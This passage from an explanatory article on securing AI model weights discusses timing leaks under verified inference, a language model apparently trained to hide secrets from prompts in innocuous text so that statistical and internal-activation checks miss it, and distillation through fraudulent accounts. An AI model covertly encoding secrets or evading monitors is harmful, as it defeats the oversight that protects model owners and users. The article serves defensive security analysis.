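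Suppose most answers take 5 seconds to write and the slowest take 60. If the trusted machine releases every answer after exactly 60 seconds, the timing carries no information, but most users wait 12 times as long. If it instead releases finished answers in a batch every 10 seconds, the average extra wait is 5 seconds. A hostile server can still leak information by holding an answer back for a later batch, and a choice among eight batches carries 3 bits. That is much less than the roughly 25 bits that could remain in the words of a verified 300-token answer, so batches may be good enough to protect weights. Under both schemes, users can no longer watch an answer appear word by word.

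### Leaks that pass every check

Verification checks whether the server ran the model correctly, so it can't detect a model that was trained to hide secrets in its answers. The trusted copy will hide them in the same way, and the answers will match. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case.

*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes a language model trained to take secrets from its prompts and hide them in harmless-looking public text. This training changes the statistics of the model's output no more than ordinary training would, so conventional tests can't detect it. A proposed alternative is to look for the secret in the model's internal calculations, but an attacker can train the model to make those look normal too. The technique mainly endangers small secrets. A model calculates with its weights but normally can't read them, unless it runs as an agent with access to the files that contain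 them.

In *distillation*, a rival sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This needs no hostile software, and because the answers are genuine, the verifier has nothing to find. Brown and colleagues note that models made this way usually perform much worse than the original, but the rival may still save a lot of research and computing. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

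A rate cap doesn't help either. If those answers averaged 1,000 tokens, together they would compress to about 2 gigabytes at 1 bit per token, a thousandth of the size of a 2-terabyte model. Rinberg and colleagues suggest other defences, including limits on how much each customer can ask, identity checks for heavy users, and withholding token probabilities. A rival with thousands of false accounts can get round the customer limits, so they depend on how well the company checks who its customers are.
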